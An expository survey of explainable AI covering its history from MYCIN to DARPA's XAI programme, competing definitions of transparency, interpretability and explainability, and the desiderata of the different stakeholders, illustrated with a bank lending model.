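# Explainable AI: The Properties It Seeks in AI Systems and the Purposes Explanations Serve

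## What explainable AI tries to achieve

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build, work with or regulate them, and to those affected by their decisions. Researchers develop explanation methods, which are procedures that produce information to help someone understand a system or one of its outputs. They do this because people want AI systems to be, for example, fair or safe, and such qualities are hard to check in a system that nobody understands.

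Lending is the standard example in explainable AI. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate the risk of each loan application, and rejects a woman's application based on the model's risk estimate. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes what different people want to know about such a model. The applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what she could change to get approved next time. The loan officer wants to check that the recommendation was justified, perhaps by looking at similar applicants who got the same result. The developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident, in order to improve it. The regulator wants to know how the model behaves as a whole and whether that behaviour complies with the law, and has little interest in this one application.

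*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) examines the clerical tasks involved in using the same kind of system. A teller who types a date of birth in the wrong order will get a meaningless score. A back-office employee who does not know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk cannot decide on the application. Zednik also notes that several of these people do not need to look inside the machine. The applicant and the regulator want to know which facts about the world drive the score, such as the applicant's income or place of birth. Knowing how the program stores and manipulates those facts is of little use to them.

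One bank interviewed for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) described an AI system that marks mortgage applications with traffic-light colours for its office staff. Interviewees at a bank thought automatic explanations for loan applicants were possible in principle, because the bank's models were fairly easy to interpret. The interviews also pointed to a non-technical difficulty, since someone would have to find out what kind of explanation different groups of customers can follow.

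### Opacity

A machine-learning model is, in effect, a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and it may have a great many of them. A lending model, for example, takes in facts about an applicant, such as income, age and address, and returns an estimate of risk. Developers choose the general form of the formula, such as a neural network or a decision tree, and collect records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. They then run a learning algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the estimates fit the records, rather than setting them by hand. The formula with its fitted parameters is the trained model.

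The developers have therefore decided how the model learns, but not which patterns it ends up using. Zednik regards this as the source of both the strength and the trouble of machine learning. The algorithm can find subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of, and for the same reason the programmer may not know what the solution is. Reading the parameters is of limited help because they interact nonlinearly, which makes it nearly impossible to trace how a particular input becomes a particular output. Many neural networks also form higher-level representations that do not map neatly onto single parameters, and knowing these representations would explain more than knowing the parameter values.

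The usual name for such models, "black box", is therefore slightly odd. As Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, observes, anyone with access to the computer can examine every bit of the model. People still lack an understanding of it, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. Zednik starts from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system did. Requiring knowledge of all of them would make nearly every computer opaque to nearly everyone, so Zednik requires only knowledge of the elements appropriate to the person's role.

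In this sense, a system is opaque to a given person when that person cannot adequately understand its workings or outputs. The same lending model can be clear enough to the teller, who has a manual, and opaque to the engineer who built it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) likewise counts the designers of deep neural networks among those who cannot understand key information about them. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for systems that a person could not come to understand with the time, money and computing power available. This limit is practical, so better explanation methods can shift it.

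Zednik cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who deny that opacity keeps anyone except developers from doing their job, and replies that they overlook how varied the jobs are. A regulator who cannot tell whether the model has learned to link a foreign birthplace with high risk will miss the discrimination. Opacity is a concern even when the outputs are correct. In an old and probably apocryphal story, a neural network learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs by the weather, because the friendly tanks all happened to have been photographed in sunshine.

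### A short history

The wish for explanations is nearly as old as AI. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces it to 1958, when John McCarthy described systems that would be transparent by design. In the 1970s, explanation became a working feature of MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on infections. MYCIN held specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and could answer questions about its reasoning by reading back the rules it had applied. A physician could ask why the program wanted a certain fact, how it had reached a conclusion, or why it had not reached a different one. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. The MYCIN team wrote in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that explanation was an early goal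 but hardly the primary one, and that they could no longer recall exactly when anyone had first stated it.

Reading back a rule shows that the program used it, but not why the rule is a good one. William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) was among the first systems to address this, by using background knowledge to justify its recommendations. Its successor, the Explainable Expert System, derived both the advice and the explanation from a single specification of what the experts knew. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long review of this literature, warns that a justification such as "The best physicians in the country supplied the rules" may persuade a user to adopt a system while teaching her nothing about where it fails.

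Research on explaining expert systems declined when the systems themselves lost favour. The review calls the two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter", though some work continued, such as work on systems that reason with probabilities. The abbreviation XAI dates from this period. Michael van Lent and colleagues used it in 2004, but it became common only with a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The agency drew up the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). By then, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had produced systems that performed very well but that their developers often did not understand.

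In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha report that the agency defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted the programme to include the psychology of explanation, and one of the programme's twelve teams worked only on that. Of the other eleven, some modified deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, some looked for types of model with a more readable structure, and some experimented on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it.

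The programme rested on an assumption that the most accurate models are the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrated this with a graph they called notional. Later results complicate the assumption. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by the programme's manager, Turek, described a technique from Berkeley that compares the evidence behind an image classification with evidence from the model's training, and uses the comparison to correct the initial classification. The technique raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent.

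Explaining a neural network is in one respect harder than explaining MYCIN. People wrote the expert system's rules, so the program already contained much of the explanation. A network has no such rules to read back, so *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* expected that the new generation of systems might struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that critics had found inadequate in the early 1980s. The same difficulty applies to large language models, the neural networks that produce text in answer to a user's request. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes them, along with generators of images, audio and video, as opaque both in practice and in principle. A user can ask a language model for its reasons and will get a fluent reply, but that reply is another output of the same network and may not describe what the network did.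 Some researchers are dissatisfied with the field's whole approach, and the subtitle of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) refers to "an overdue paradigm shift".

### Kinds of explanation

The literature often draws two distinctions. The first concerns where the explanation comes from. An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to understand directly, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. If the bank used such a list to make lending decisions, the list itself would be the explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. Some of these procedures only compare the model's inputs with its outputs and need no access to its internals.

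Inherently interpretable models and post hoc explanations both have drawbacks. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, note that inherently interpretable models can predict less well, and that "interpretable" often means interpretable to people with technical training. Post hoc explanations, too, are often interpretable only to people with that training. They also use one complicated algorithm to explain another, which Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find ironic in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, and the explanation can misdescribe the original algorithm. In one of their examples, the explanation for a credit decision cites the applicant's stable employment, which the model never used.

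The other distinction is how much the explanation covers. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this woman's refusal. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, often through a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Héder points out that "local" is nearly literal here, since the explanation should also hold for inputs close by in a mathematical space. How far it holds beyond them is uncertain, and Langer and colleagues caution that local explanations may not be representative of the model's decisions overall.

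The two distinctions are independent. With a short rule list, the regulator can read all the rules, and the applicant can read just the one that applied to her. With a neural network, both would need post hoc methods, probably different ones. A language model that states reasons for its answers fits a further category from Arya and colleagues, the self-explaining model, which generates local explanations but may not be directly understandable itself.

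### From method to purpose

An explanation is rarely an end in itself. The applicant wants a loan, or at least a fair hearing. Langer and colleagues, a team from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, use the word desideratum for any such interest, goal, need or demand that someone has regarding an AI system, and they set out the steps by which explanations are supposed to serve one:

explanation method → explanatory information → understanding → satisfaction of a desideratum

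In the lending case, a method might show that a higher income would have led to approval. This may help the applicant understand what counted against her, so that she can, for example, reapply later or dispute the figure the bank had on file. A regulator who never uses the system directly may rely on an explanation from a developer, who must first understand it.

Context affects how much people understand from an explanation. Someone short of time understands less from the same information, and technical detail that helps an experienced developer can confuse a novice. Context also affects what that understanding achieves. Langer and colleagues cite a study by René Kizilcec in which explanatory information changed people's judgments of a procedure's fairness only when the outcome had gone against their expectations.

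The model is useful when an explanation fails, because it gives an order in which to look for the fault. Suppose a bank's loan officers want a system with fair outputs and are still dissatisfied after an explanation. If they cannot tell whether the outputs are fair, they don't understand the system well enough, and the next things to check are the information they received and then the method that produced it. If they can tell that the outputs are unfair, a better explanation won't help, and someone has to change the system. More understanding can even make a desideratum such as trust harder to satisfy, since a user who learns under what conditions a system fails may justifiably trust it less than before.

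Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the chain to identify three places to test an explanation. One is the information itself. Researchers can check its faithfulness, meaning whether it correctly describes what the model does, or ask people to rate on a five-point scale whether the explanation is satisfying and detailed enough. But readers may not understand faithful information, and they may be satisfied with an explanation that taught them nothing.

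Researchers can also test understanding. Some use the size of the model as a proxy, assuming that small models are easier to understand, but some large models are more comprehensible than smaller ones. Others ask people whether they now understand the system, but people can sincerely believe they do and still answer questions about it wrongly. Asking people to do a task, such as naming the factors that most affect the system's outputs, gives stronger evidence.

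Finally, researchers can measure the desired outcome directly, such as how much people trust the system or how well they work with it. This comes closest to measuring what the explanation is for, but it reveals little about why an explanation worked or failed, and it can mislead. An explanation may raise trust simply because its presence makes the output look justified, even if people understand the system no better, and such trust may well be misplaced.

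Success at one link does not establish success at the next. Researchers in the DARPA programme, who ran user studies with some 12,700 participants, found such gaps. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, found that people form "fantastically wrong" pictures of how an AI system works, and that these pictures are often hard to correct. In Turek's summary of the studies, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave them, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough for the help to matter.

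## Transparency, interpretability, explainability and the other perspicuity properties

The vocabulary for what makes a system understandable is large and unsettled. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) observe in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that data scientists prefer "interpretability", while most policy documents use "explainability". Speith (2023) cites a literature review in *Building Bridges for Better Machines* that collected 36 related terms. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2021) propose in *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* to group explainability, transparency, traceability, explicability, interpretability, understandability and similar qualities under "perspicuity", which means being clear and easy to understand.

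### Perspicuity as a requirement

The proposal belongs to requirements engineering, the part of software development in which people work out what a system must do and how well. Calculating a risk score is a function of the bank's lending system, while speed and security are qualities that a customer can demand in the contract. Sterz and colleagues argue that the perspicuity properties form a distinct class of such qualities, which brings new requirements and new difficulties. For example, the bank might demand that a loan officer can find out the main reasons for any refusal within a minute.

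*Towards Perspicuity Requirements* gives legal, societal and moral reasons for this, and also appeals to consistency within requirements engineering. Interviews with two of its four authors illustrate some of these reasons. In *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*, Hermanns and Steffen (2025) discuss the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen university applicants. Engineers then have to decide how the system should communicate with the person who oversees it. In *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum*, Baum and Steffen (2025) mention the moral aim of enabling people who act on a system's outputs to decide responsibly.

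Hermanns also sees the problem outside AI. His prime example is the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers gave engine software functions that worked against the interests of car owners and society. The software contained no AI, but it was so complex that its workings stayed hidden. Some seven years after the discovery, courts were still hearing cases that were partly about deciphering the software. "Explainable AI" is a poor name for what was missing there, and Speith also considers it too narrow. The Center for Perspicuous Computing, a research centre in Saarbrücken and Dresden, therefore works on computer systems in general. It aims to support perspicuity while a system is being designed, while it runs, and when someone inspects it after a malfunction.

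Many authors use a more familiar word for the whole family. Speith himself chooses "machine explainability", and *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) likewise treats explainability as a broader concept that covers interpretability. Others use transparency as the broader term. According to the European project PANELFIT, the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, a study of organisations' own ethical guidelines, found that these also treat explainability as an integral part of transparency. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, instead lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

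Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as part of transparency, and note that Waltl and Vogl do the reverse. They think such differences matter only as a sign that nobody agrees on what the words mean. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) argues that the distinctions do matter, at least in medicine, when developers have to document evidence that a model works, researchers compare methods across studies, or a regulator asks what a claim about a model means. The choice of umbrella term probably does little harm, but confusion about the individual properties does more, because a bank can promise "transparency" and keep the promise in a sense that is useless to the person who asked for it.

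### What the main words mean

**Transparency** has two common senses. One is access to information about a system. Beaudouin and colleagues use the term for making information about an algorithm's inner workings available for scrutiny, and they stress that this information may be raw and hard to follow. Baum uses it similarly, and includes information about the training data and the system's role in a decision procedure. For large language models, *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) takes access to mean that the developer discloses the model's parameters, lets users observe additional features such as filters and calls to other tools, and documents the data and the training.

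In the other sense, a transparent model is one that people can understand. Speith finds this usage common in machine learning. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), for example, calls a model transparent if it is interpretable by itself. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) objects that this sense concerns only the algorithm, while the AI Act calls for a broader transparency. Baum, Baum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Transparent Transparency Developing a Scheme for Understanding Transparency Requirements* that it often remains unclear what a legal transparency requirement demands, from whom, and how they should meet it.

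**Interpretability** usually concerns how simple a model is. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls a system interpretable if its complexity is low enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both the output and the causal process behind it. In 10 of the 15 practitioner interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), interpretability meant understanding the model and its inner workings, regardless of any particular output. But a NIST draft (2021) nearly reversed the labels, tying "explainability" to whether people can easily understand how the model operates and "interpretability" to whether they can use the output to make a meaningful decision.

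*Bridging the Transparency Gap* defines **explainability** minimally. A system is explainable if its output comes with a further, automatically generated output that has the form of an explanation. Only the form matters, so the explanation could be false. Arrieta and colleagues, as summarised in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), distinguish explainability from interpretability differently. They treat interpretability as a passive characteristic that lets people make sense of a model, and explainability as an active one that involves clarifying the model for a particular audience.

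Speith collected nine quotations on how interpretability and explainability relate, and some contradict each other. One author prefers "explainability" because lay people affected by a decision must be able to follow the explanation. Another reserves "explainable AI" for what data scientists can work out about black-box models, and says that interpretability lets users of all experience levels understand a model. A third equates the two. Speith proposes that interpretability research connects concepts people understand with processes inside the system. For example, it lets a researcher say that certain artificial neurons respond to curves in a picture, when she would otherwise see only that they are active. Explainability research then communicates these findings to different kinds of people. On this view, explainability requires interpretability, which often helps only experts.

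**Traceability** is also ambiguous. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a system is traceable if an external auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output. The EU's expert group, quoted in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), says developers should record the data, the algorithms and the decisions so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. A bank that kept perfect records of a network no auditor can follow would meet only the second standard. The expert group also uses **explicability** broadly, counting traceability, auditability and honest communication about what a system can do among "explicability measures".

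**Understandability** is the term closest to the goal of explainable AI. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines it as a system's ability to make a person understand its behaviour and reasoning, and defines explainability as the ability to provide information that helps the person do so. The health-care survey treats a separate term as unnecessary and includes understandability in interpretability.

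These disagreements have persisted. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds the terminology inconsistent and attributes this to intuitions that differ between disciplines. A technical specification from ISO (2025), the international standards body, has both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title.

### Lipton's analysis of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is a much-cited attempt to say what people mean when they call a model interpretable. Lipton complained that papers routinely declared models interpretable without defining the word, which gave the claims a "quasi-scientific character". He was particularly sceptical of the common claim that linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, are interpretable and neural networks are not. He used "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works, and found that people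 apply the term to the whole model, to its parts, or to the algorithm that trained it.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Suppose the bank gives an applicant three points for each late payment and two for each open loan, and refuses anyone with more than ten points. An applicant with two late payments and three open loans has twelve points, and she can check the refusal by hand. Lipton points out that a large model may need little work for one prediction. A decision tree that is ten yes-or-no questions deep may contain 1,023 questions, but each applicant has to answer only ten of them. An applicant could easily follow her own path through a tree that a regulator would struggle to take in as a whole.

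Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. One of Lipton's examples is a decision tree with a branch for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. In a lending model, the weight on "number of late payments" has an intuitive meaning even if the model has thousands of other inputs and nobody could do the sum by hand. A model with three anonymised inputs would be easy to calculate but impossible to interpret part by part. Lipton warns that intuitive readings can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a reader who sees only that weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

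Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton notes that training a linear model provably arrives at a single solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. If the bank retrains a linear model every month on new loan records, its engineers know in advance that training will reach a single solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep learning. This transparency may reassure an engineer, but it does not explain why the applicant was refused.

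Once these notions are separated, the general claim about linear models no longer holds. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model's interpretability depends as much on its size and the choice of inputs as on its type.

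Lipton also identifies a rival notion of interpretability, the ability to give reasons. People often call human decision-makers interpretable in this sense, although nobody can simulate a brain, break it down into meaningful parts or prove how it learns. The reasons people give are post hoc explanations, so someone who demands transparency from a machine but accepts stated reasons from a loan officer is using two different standards. Lipton does not say that either standard is right, and he grants that post hoc explanations can give people useful information.

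### Explainability as a relation

Simulatability depends on how much a person can calculate. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) define explainability so that it also depends on the people involved. They reviewed 229 papers and found that definitions disagreed about what a system should explain, to whom, in what context, and who or what gives the explanation. They then discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists, and agreed on one that treats these points as variables.

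Under the definition, a system S is explainable to an addressee A, with respect to an aspect X of the system and in a context C, if there is an explainer E that can enable A to understand X in C by giving A information I. This information is the explanation. The aspect may be, for example, the criteria behind a decision, the model's internal parameters, its accuracy, or what it knows about the user. The context includes the task, the time available and what is at stake.

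In the lending case, the same system and the same information can give opposite results:

| | Developer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The lending model | The lending model |
| Aspect | The factors behind one refusal | The factors behind one refusal |
| Context | An afternoon at work, with test data at hand | A few minutes with a letter |
| Explainer | An analysis program | The same program, whose output the bank forwards |
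| Information | Sixty coded inputs, ranked by their effect on the score | The same ranking |
| Result | She sees that a debt ratio counted most | She cannot tell what the codes stand for |

With this explainer, the bank has made the refusal explainable to the developer but not to the applicant. It could make the refusal explainable to the applicant too without changing the model, for instance by having an employee translate the three highest-ranked inputs into plain language. Explainability in this sense therefore depends on the people, information and circumstances involved. An engineer cannot certify it by examining the model alone, though she could perhaps certify simulatability that way. Chazette and colleagues think defining explainability by understanding has a practical advantage, because researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires or usability tests. Philosophers have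 given several accounts of what understanding consists of.

The phrase "there is an explainer" must mean an explainer that the addressee can consult in the given context. If it covered any explainer that someone could in principle provide, almost every system would be explainable to almost everyone, given a patient enough teacher, and a requirement of explainability would rule out almost nothing.

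### Requirements for self-explainable systems

Leue and colleagues compared this definition with three similar ones and refined it. Their main change was to separate the explaining system from the system being explained. In their example, a man gives up on ordering from a smart coffee machine after several tries, and an app later tells him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app explains the machine's behavior at a different time and in different circumstances from the failed order. A system is self-explainable if it can explain itself without another system's help. A lending program that states its own reasons would qualify, while a network that needs a separate analysis program would be explainable only with that program. Leue and colleagues also add a goal to the definition, such as trust, because an explanation that serves one goal may not serve another.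 They use "post-hoc" to mean that an explanation comes after the event, which is not the usual sense in explainable AI.

Leue and colleagues then derive nine requirements. The explaining system must be able to produce explanations, which requires models of the user, the context, the system it explains and the explanation itself. The explanation must help any typical member of the target group to understand, so its presentation must be easy to follow and its content must make sense to that group. The system should be able to adapt the timing of an explanation and to vary its scope from a single event to general behaviour. An explanation must also be correct, meaning it follows from provably correct models of the system and its context. Finally, it must be good, which they define as being correct and measurably improving understanding.

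Their final definition requires an explanation to be correct and measurably helpful. They concede that neither is strictly necessary for something to be an explanation, but consider explanations based on false information undesirable. This makes their definition much stricter than Chazette and colleagues' definition, which mentions neither proof nor measurement. Under their definition, a bank could not call a plausible letter an explanation until it had proved the content correct and tested whether applicants understood it.

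It is doubtful that many AI systems could meet this standard. Leue and colleagues argue that explanations of software can be completely correct because software corresponds to models "from the ground up", though they admit that models of the context involve idealisation. The argument suits software that engineers built from a specification. A trained network's parameters also describe it exactly, but it is harder to prove that a two-line summary follows from millions of parameters. Leue and colleagues checked their list against two invented traffic scenarios, in which a control system reroutes a commuter and guides an ambulance driver through a junction. The scenarios show why someone might want each requirement, but not that a single system can fulfil them all.

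### Unreadable code and hidden models

Suppose the bank publishes the complete code of its lending system and every parameter of the neural network inside it. If transparency means access, the model is now fully transparent. It is still not simulatable, since nobody can work through the calculation, and the parameters have no clear meaning. An auditor may also be unable to trace a decision. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* points out that a system made entirely of white-box parts can still be too large to trace. Publishing the code and parameters also does not directly help the applicant.

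Publication may still make the system explainable to people who could never read the code, because a researcher with the right tools can now analyse the network and tell the applicant what counted against her. Beaudouin and colleagues therefore think that disclosing code and data makes sense in a high-stakes lawsuit or an accident investigation, but that in other situations it may add little to general understanding of the system.

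Now suppose that the bank keeps the model secret but tells the applicant in writing that it refused the loan because of two missed payments last year and would otherwise have approved it. She understands this perfectly. The model is not transparent at all in the access sense, but the refusal seems explainable to her. Doran and colleagues allow for such cases by calling some models comprehensible but opaque. The health-care survey argues that this category is not needed in practice, because hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe a model, and a measure of the explanation's faithfulness already captures that problem.

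That answer works for people who can measure faithfulness, but the applicant cannot, so a true letter and a merely soothing one look the same to her. Lipton raised this worry about the EU's proposed right to explanation, where he saw no settled way to prove that an explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing". The definitions also disagree if the letter is false. A definition based on form alone still counts the system as explainable. Under the definition from Chazette and colleagues, the system is explainable only if false information can make someone understand the refusal, which it cannot on an ordinary reading of "understand". For Leue and colleagues, the false letter is not an explanation at all.

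Access and understanding can each occur without the other, so a requirement should state which it demands. Giving the regulator access and the applicant a clear letter may serve both better than publishing everything, provided the regulator has the expertise to check the letters. Hermanns doubts that regulators always have it. He says Germany's motor vehicle authority could measure exhaust emissions but knew little about analysing software.

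### Means or ends

Most authors value perspicuity as a means to other goals. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as one input to accountability, which they place at the top of their hierarchy. The Center for Perspicuous Computing's *Perspicuity and Societal Risk*, a project on law and psychology, studies perspicuity as a way to make human oversight effective and reduce risk. Lipton explains that people ask for interpretability to check requirements that an algorithm's objective leaves out. For example, a hiring algorithm should select productive employees ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics and legality into the number it maximises.

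Speith discusses critics who think researchers should look for direct ways to make systems fair or safe, because nobody can guarantee that explanations will contribute enough. He replies that explanations have already helped to identify many biased systems, and that they seem to be the most direct way to achieve some aims, such as assigning responsibility. This reply defends explanations as a good means for now, and it would be weaker for any aim that people found a better way to achieve.

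Speith accepts that understanding can sometimes be a goal in itself. Lipton mentions that a person might feel more at ease with a model she understands even if the understanding "served no obvious purpose". But that comfort is still a benefit to her, and a reassuring falsehood might provide it equally well. Chazette and colleagues hint at a stronger position when they remark that providing explanations can count as ethical in itself. Suppose the bank was right to refuse the applicant, and she can do nothing to improve her chances and has no right of appeal. Anyone who thinks the bank still owes her its reasons values the explanation for more than its effects.

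The difference matters in practice when an explanation fails. If the explanation was only meant to help loan officers make better decisions, and tests show that it does not, the bank can drop it. But if the bank owes the applicant an explanation and she cannot understand the one she is given, the bank has to find one she can.

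## What people want from explanations

People who value explanations as a means to an end have to say what that end is. Langer and colleagues collected researchers' answers by using a term search to find more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present explainable AI as indispensable for satisfying some desideratum. They compiled a table of 29 desiderata, including acceptance and verification, and recorded who is likely to hold each one and what evidence the publications offered that explanations help satisfy it.

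### Who the stakeholders are

Langer and colleagues divide stakeholders into five classes. Users work with a system's outputs, as the loan officer does. Developers design, program and build the system. Affected parties, such as the applicant, are the people the system's decisions concern, often without their knowledge. Deployers decide where to introduce a system, as the bank's management would. Regulators, who include lawyers, politicians and ethicists, set the legal and ethical norms. One person can belong to several classes, as a loan officer does when she applies for a mortgage at her own bank.

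*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) instead distinguishes developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Theorists want to understand neural networks in general, whether or not anyone builds a product with them. Users include everyone involved in a process that an AI system affects. At an insurance company, the users would be the employee who runs the pricing tool, the director and the clients. The five-class scheme puts these three in separate classes, which seems right because the director and a client may want opposite things from the tool.

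Preece and colleagues also note that developers, theorists and ethicists write the vast majority of the literature on explanation, while users generally write none of it. Much of any list of desiderata compiled from that literature will therefore be what researchers think users want. Langer and colleagues warn that their classes come mainly from computer science and may leave someone out. One possible omission is the data subject, which an earlier scheme by Tomsett and colleagues defines as a person whose personal data was used to train the system. The bank's past borrowers are data subjects, and they may care how the bank uses their records even if they never apply for another loan.

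*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the standard IEEE P7001, which grades transparency separately for five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system could therefore score well for end users and badly for accident investigators. On the end users' scale, level 0 is no transparency, level 3 requires answers to "why?" questions about specific cases, and level 4 requires answers to "what if?" questions.

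### What each class wants

Langer and colleagues single out two desiderata for each class. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

| Class | Desideratum | What an explanation might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Usability | The loan officer can connect the score with what she knows about the applicant |
| | Trust | She can tell when to follow the score and when to question it |
| Developers | Verification | The developer notices that the model relies on an irrelevant input |
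| | Performance | He finds faulty or missing kinds of training records and corrects them |
| Affected parties | Fairness | The applicant learns whether her gender or ethnicity played a part |
| | Morality and ethics | She learns whether the decision rests on morally acceptable considerations |
| Deployers | Acceptance | Staff who understand the system are less likely to leave it unused |
| | Legal compliance | The management can check that the system does not discriminate |
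| Regulators | Trustworthiness | The regulator can judge whether the system deserves to be trusted |
| | Accountability | She can find out who is to blame for a mistake |

In this table, trust means appropriate trust. An officer who trusts the system too little checks every score by hand and gains nothing from having it, while one who trusts it too much passes on its errors. (Experiments on whether explanations produce appropriate trust come later.) Acceptance differs from trust because a persuasive explanation could lead people to accept a bad system. In Langer and colleagues' account, the deployer fears that employees will reject a system that works properly, so acceptance is worth having only if the system works.

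Trustworthiness is the vaguest of the ten. Langer and colleagues note that the EU's expert group on AI calls it essential but does not define it, saying only that trustworthy systems are lawful, ethical and robust. The other desiderata are vague too. Langer and colleagues took most of the names from the publications, and suspect that different authors use the same name for different things. For example, an applicant who asks for fairness probably means how the bank treated her, while a regulator is more likely to mean how the bank treats whole groups, and may need a different explanation to assess that.

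Where a publication did not say who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a class, mostly by common sense. The pairings are therefore plausible guesses that need to be checked by asking the people concerned. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) did this for generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material, in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers.

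End-users, builders and policymakers wanted much the same from transparency, above all assurance of accuracy and privacy. But only 28 per cent of end-users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders and 49 per cent of policymakers. Smith and colleagues also asked respondents to rate the importance of 13 features, including plain-language explanations, source citations and independent audits, and to say whether a tool they used had each one. The gap between importance and availability was much larger for end-users than for builders.

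Priorities also shifted with the situation, and people's professional roles mattered more in scenarios that involved those roles. This is evidence against reading the table above as a fixed list of what each class wants, since a person's goal at the time may matter as much as their class. However, the survey is a limited check on the table because it asked about transparency but left out most of the other desiderata, and it had no separate group for affected parties such as refused applicants. The researchers also recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts and referrals.

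### Claims and evidence

Langer and colleagues sorted the publications by whether they had tested their claims. Most claimed that explanations would help satisfy a desideratum but did not test this empirically. Of the few that did, some found the expected benefit, some found it only for certain explanation methods, and some had inconclusive results.

The table of desiderata thus mainly lists what researchers hope explanations will achieve. Some of these hopes rest on strong reasoning. A developer who sees that an image classifier responds to the background, for example, has clearly learned something useful for verification. It is less clear that an explanation will make loan officers accept a system or feel responsible for its decisions, because that depends on how people react.

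Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made a much larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of these, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a study with people.

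The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues searched for words such as "user" or "human" in front of words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but their list did not include "study", so they could have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study". They respond to such concerns by arguing that even a tenfold error would put the share at only 7 per cent. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which they cite, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had evaluated a method with users. That is probably the better estimate for papers at that level.

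Even one in five is low for a field meant to help people understand, and some of the existing studies are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many evaluations, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was plainly bad.

### Knowing that a system is fair and making it fair

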